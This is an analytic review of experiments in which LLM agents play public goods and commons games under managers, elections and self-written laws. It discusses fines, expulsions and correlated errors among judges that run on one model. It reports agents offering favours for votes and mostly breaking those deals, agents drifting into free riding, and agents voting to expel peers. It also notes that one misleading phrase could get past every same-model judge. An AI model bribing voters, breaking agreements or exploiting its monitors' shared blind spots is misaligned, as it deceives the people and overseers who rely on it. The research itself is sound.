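Faulkner and colleagues ran 640 simulations with GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Groups with elected leaders had 55.4% higher total harvests and lasted 128.6% longer than groups without leaders. But the leaders couldn't fine anyone, limit a harvest or exclude an agent. They helped detect violations and could criticise violators in the discussion, as could every other agent. The result therefore concerns leadership and information, not the enforcement of group rules, which Faulkner and colleagues leave for later work.

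Even the effect of leadership is uncertain. In elections with eight agents, four were candidates prompted to have personalities such as "altruistic" or "competitive", while leaderless groups contained only neutral agents. Some candidates took very little for themselves, which would help the resource last regardless of who won. The leader's personality also strongly affected the results. With GPT-4o and honest prompts, the average total harvest was 118 without a leader, 179 with an elected leader, 221 with a permanent leader who cared about the group, and 101 with a permanent competitive leader.

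### Managers with the power to fine

In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026), five agents, one of them the manager, played a public goods game for 20 rounds. Each agent received 20 tokens per round, and each token contributed returned 0.32 tokens to every agent. Only the manager saw individual contributions. From its own earnings, it could spend up to 10 tokens on punishment and 10 on rewards. Each token spent took three tokens from a worker or gave a worker three.

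A worker that keeps all 20 tokens gains 20 × 0.68 = 13.6. The manager can remove more than this by spending 5 tokens, so its budget can deter two complete free riders at once. If all four workers free ride, the manager can take an average of only 7.5 tokens from each.

The models were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3, Grok 3 and Qwen Plus. Grok agents cooperated 16% of the time with neither talk nor a manager, 95% with talk alone, and 100% with talk and a manager who could punish them. Seyedin and colleagues describe Grok as rising from 16% to 100% once a manager could punish it, but that comparison also includes the effect of talk. The same problem affects the improvement in Qwen, which cooperated 0% of the time with neither, 62% with talk alone, and between 56% and 76% with both.

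The measure is also generous, because it counts any contribution above zero as cooperation. The results vary a lot between experiments. In groups of identical agents with no manager and no communication, Gemini cooperated 96% of the time in one experiment and 55.5% in another. The paper reports five trials per setting in one place and two to five in another, and gives no measure of uncertainty.

A comparison of mixed groups is cleaner, because agents could talk whether or not there was a manager. Each group contained five of the six models. With an elected manager, cooperation was 99% to 100% in every mix. Without one, it was only 0.5 percentage points lower in the mix that excluded Qwen, but 9 to 19.5 points lower in the five that included it. In the mixes with both Qwen and Grok, these two models drifted towards contributing nothing by the end. A single Qwen agent among four Claude agents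 cooperated without a manager, and cooperation in that group stayed at 99.5%.

This suggests that a central enforcer helps most when a group contains more than one likely free rider. Fines may not be the reason, because removing the manager also removed the rewards, the elections and the only agent that saw individual contributions. None of the twelve experiments compares managers that can only punish with managers that can only reward.

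In results from Seyedin and colleagues, Qwen workers cooperated 91% to 95% of the time under a Claude, Grok or GPT-4o manager, compared with 56% to 76% in groups made up entirely of Qwen. These figures are evidence against their conclusion that cooperation depends on who the workers are rather than who manages them.

Elections did little to keep managers accountable. Agents voted every five rounds, but groups built on one model never replaced a manager in 27 elections, and mixed groups did so in only 4 of 48. Challengers usually split the opposing vote. Permanent managers were slightly more effective than elected ones, whereas farmers in Uganda contributed more under monitors they had elected. When the job paid 5 tokens a round, three models that had never offered private deals began offering them, typically promising favours for votes, and Qwen offered more than twice as many as before.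 Both sides kept only 18% of the deals that the researchers could trace.

### Groups that write their own penalties

In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026), the whole group holds the power to sanction. Five agents fish from a shared lake for up to 12 rounds, and each needs 7 units per round to survive. After fishing, any agent can propose a law as a short computer program. Software tests the program on a copy of the game and shows voters a summary of what it would do. If a majority approves, the law runs automatically in every later round. It can limit catches, impose penalties, move resources between agents or expel a member.

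These powers are real. The software applies each penalty, so no agent can leave the punishing to others, but the agents still have to write and pass the law.

Rehm tested eight models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Alibaba's Qwen family and Mistral, with five runs per model in each condition. When the lake could feed everyone, all the agents avoided starvation for the full 12 rounds in 21 of 40 runs without laws and 30 of 40 with them. This difference is significant before correcting for six comparisons (p = 0.035) but not after (p = 0.21). When food was scarce, laws made no significant difference.

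| Kind of law | Share of all proposals | Share of these that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Catch limits | 46.6% | 35.4% |
| Payments to agents in need | 29.5% | 23.4% |
| Expulsion, with the victim named in the summary | 16.9% | 1.6% |
| Expulsion, with nobody affected yet | 4.5% | 7.1% |

The most common successful laws were catch limits, so the benefit may have come mainly from regimentation rather than sanctions. Many of the expulsions weren't sanctions either. When the lake couldn't feed five agents, the group had a reason to remove someone even if nobody had broken a rule.

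Rehm tested why expulsions failed by taking one law from a run and changing only when it would take effect. Voters approved it 8.3% of the time when the summary named the agent it would remove at once, and 54.7% when the removal would come later and the summary named nobody. Two thirds of voters on the delayed version mentioned the removal in their reasons, so most understood it. A platform might therefore get agents to agree on penalties more easily before anyone has broken a norm. But agents may also approve harsh penalties more readily when they don't have to think about who will suffer them.

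In one condition, a single "dictator" could pass laws without a vote. During severe scarcity, this raised the share of runs without starvation from 2.5% to 15%, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Letting the agents reason at length raised it to 27.5%, mostly because they proposed and passed more laws that reduced the group's size. This suggests that reasoning doesn't always make agents worse at cooperating.

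The dictator could decide the law, but the same software applied it, so the condition doesn't compare a central punisher with peers. None of these language-model studies varies only who may punish. Seyedin and colleagues come closest with their mixed groups, but no group in their study lets every agent punish. A proper test would keep the model, the prompts, what agents can see and the cost of punishment the same, and let one agent punish in some groups and every agent punish in others. Fischer and colleagues ran this kind of test with people in Bonn.

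### Rules from agents and rules from an optimiser

*Internal vs. External* (Niranjani, Kumar and Tan, 2026) examines who should write the rules. Groups of six agents running on GPT-OSS-120B played a public goods game, a resource-gathering game on a grid, and a trading game. Some groups wrote their own rules, with proposals and a majority vote every ten turns. Others received fixed rules from an optimiser, a program that had used a language model to generate and test many sets of rules beforehand. A third set had no rules.

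In the public goods game, each agent received 10 tokens per round and the game multiplied contributions by 1.5. Under the optimiser's rules, agents were supposed to contribute all 10 tokens and spend 1 token punishing anyone who contributed less. Each token spent on punishment removed 3 from the target. With six players, an agent gains 7.5 tokens by contributing nothing instead of 10. If all five others follow the rules, it loses 15 to punishment, and three punishers are enough to make free riding unprofitable.

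In this mixed design, an outside authority writes the norm and every agent enforces it. The researchers scored groups on productivity, survival and harm. In the public goods game, groups with the optimiser's rules scored 0.472, compared with 0.376 for groups that wrote their own. The optimiser's rules also did better on the grid, but neither method helped in trading.

Niranjani and colleagues report that none of 30 rule-writing runs proposed punishment. This is too broad, because their own examples of agent-written rules include a 5% penalty for low contributions, but the agents never proposed punishment that members pay to impose. The runs also covered three games, so agents did not always have the same reason to consider punishment. A 5% penalty would be far too weak to deter free riding. Even if it applied to all 10 tokens, a free rider would lose half a token, against a gain of 7.5.

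The paper suggests that groups are reluctant to authorise punishment of their own members. Another possible reason is that the game removed the poorest agent every ten rounds, so an agent that paid to punish moved closer to elimination. The optimiser did not face that risk.

The comparison also doesn't show that punishment produced the higher score. The same set of rules included a direct instruction to contribute everything, which might have raised the score on its own. Testing that instruction without the punishment rule would separate the two effects.

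The optimiser's fixed rules became a problem when the game's multiplier changed to 0.75. At that multiplier, six contributions of 10 tokens shrink from 60 to 45 in total, so contributing destroys value. The rules still required agents to contribute everything and punish those who refused. Groups under these rules now scored 0.477, below groups without rules (0.513) and groups that wrote their own (0.536). An outside authority can prescribe the punishment that members avoid proposing, but someone then has to notice when the norm has become harmful.

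### Cooperation without a norm

Agents can cooperate even if their group has no norm. In Seyedin and colleagues' baseline, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 couldn't communicate or be punished, it contributed an average of 10 of its 20 tokens. Teo found that Qwen models trained to follow instructions initially contributed more than versions without that training. Agents like these may already tend to cooperate, so a group of them would look as if it had a contribution norm from the first round.

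When Teo told the 32-billion-parameter model how much the others would contribute, it raised its own contribution by about 0.5 to 0.7 tokens for each extra token from them, much like people who cooperate conditionally. This result isn't conclusive either, because the model might have inferred that it ought to contribute or might just have matched the number in the prompt.

Changing the multiplier gives a better clue. If agents keep contributing when this makes everyone poorer, and similar agents without the rule do not, the rule is probably the cause. A researcher could test whether a norm has arisen without written rules by adding an agent that breaks the apparent norm. If the others object, punish it or ask it to explain itself, they are treating the pattern as something an agent ought to follow. If they just copy the newcomer, the pattern may have been only a shared habit. An operator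 that mistakes such a habit for a norm could remove enforcement and then find that no agent defends the rule.

### Fair penalties and ways back

Bad enforcement can also produce a high cooperation rate. A manager might get every worker to contribute by fining compliant workers at random and threatening worse. It therefore makes sense to judge an institution also on proportionality (whether penalties fit the violation) and repair (whether the harm can be remedied and the violator's standing restored).

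Seyedin and colleagues' game makes proportionate fines difficult. A worker that holds back 1 token gains 0.68, but a manager that spends a whole token on punishment takes 3 from that worker, and one that spends its full budget takes 30. The cooperation rate would be the same after either fine, because the worker had already contributed something.

Those fines also don't compensate the other workers for their loss, because the tokens are destroyed. Rehm's agents could write a law that moves resources from a violator to those it harmed. They could also write one that permanently removes a member, even if the decision was a mistake. The penalties in the Cournot market were easier to recover from, because warnings and suspensions expired.

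Agents may respond to these concerns if someone raises them. In another of Rehm's tests, voters read in a note that removal required a documented violation, public evidence and a prior warning, none of which the proposed law provided. Approval for removing another agent fell by 28 percentage points. A note that the removed agent would not survive lowered it by only 10. Procedure seems to have mattered more to these voters than the severity of the penalty, so a platform that wants proportionate sanctions probably shouldn't rely on agents to object to harsh ones.

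### Many enforcers, one model

Letting many agents judge a case is supposed to protect against individual mistakes. Suppose each of five agents has a 10% chance of wrongly finding a compliant agent guilty, and three must agree before it is punished. If their mistakes are independent, they wrongly punish a compliant agent in about 0.9% of cases. If all five run on the same model, read the same evidence and always make the same mistakes, the figure is 10%. If their mistakes coincide in half the cases and are independent in the other half, it is about 5.4%, roughly six times the rate for fully independent mistakes.

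The votes in Rehm's study suggest how similar copies of a model can be. When the expulsion law would take effect later, GPT-5.4 Nano mentioned the removal in 95% of its reasons, and no voter that mentioned it approved the law. With Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen 3.5 122B, every voter that mentioned the removal approved the law. Five agents running on one of these models would provide far fewer than five independent opinions. Their shared opinion may be right, but if it is wrong, a vote won't correct it.

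In Teo's results, the 1.5- and 14-billion-parameter models punished high contributors more from the first round. In a group of such agents, adding punishers would mean more punishment for the agents that contribute most.

Shared errors reduce the benefit of having many judges more than the benefit of having many monitors. Copies of the same model can still read different posts, and each can report a forbidden post it sees even if they would all judge that post the same way. But if five copies would reach the same judgment, using all five costs five times as much as using one and adds little accuracy. An attacker who finds one phrase that misleads the model can also get past all of them.

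A central judge running on that model would make the same mistakes, so the peers' shared errors are not in themselves an argument for centralisation. Peers may still have different owners, instructions and evidence, and no single operator can silence them all. A platform that wants independent judgements could require judges from different model families, though models with similar training may still share some errors. It could measure this overlap by giving the judges the same set of cases with known answers and counting how often they get the same case wrong.
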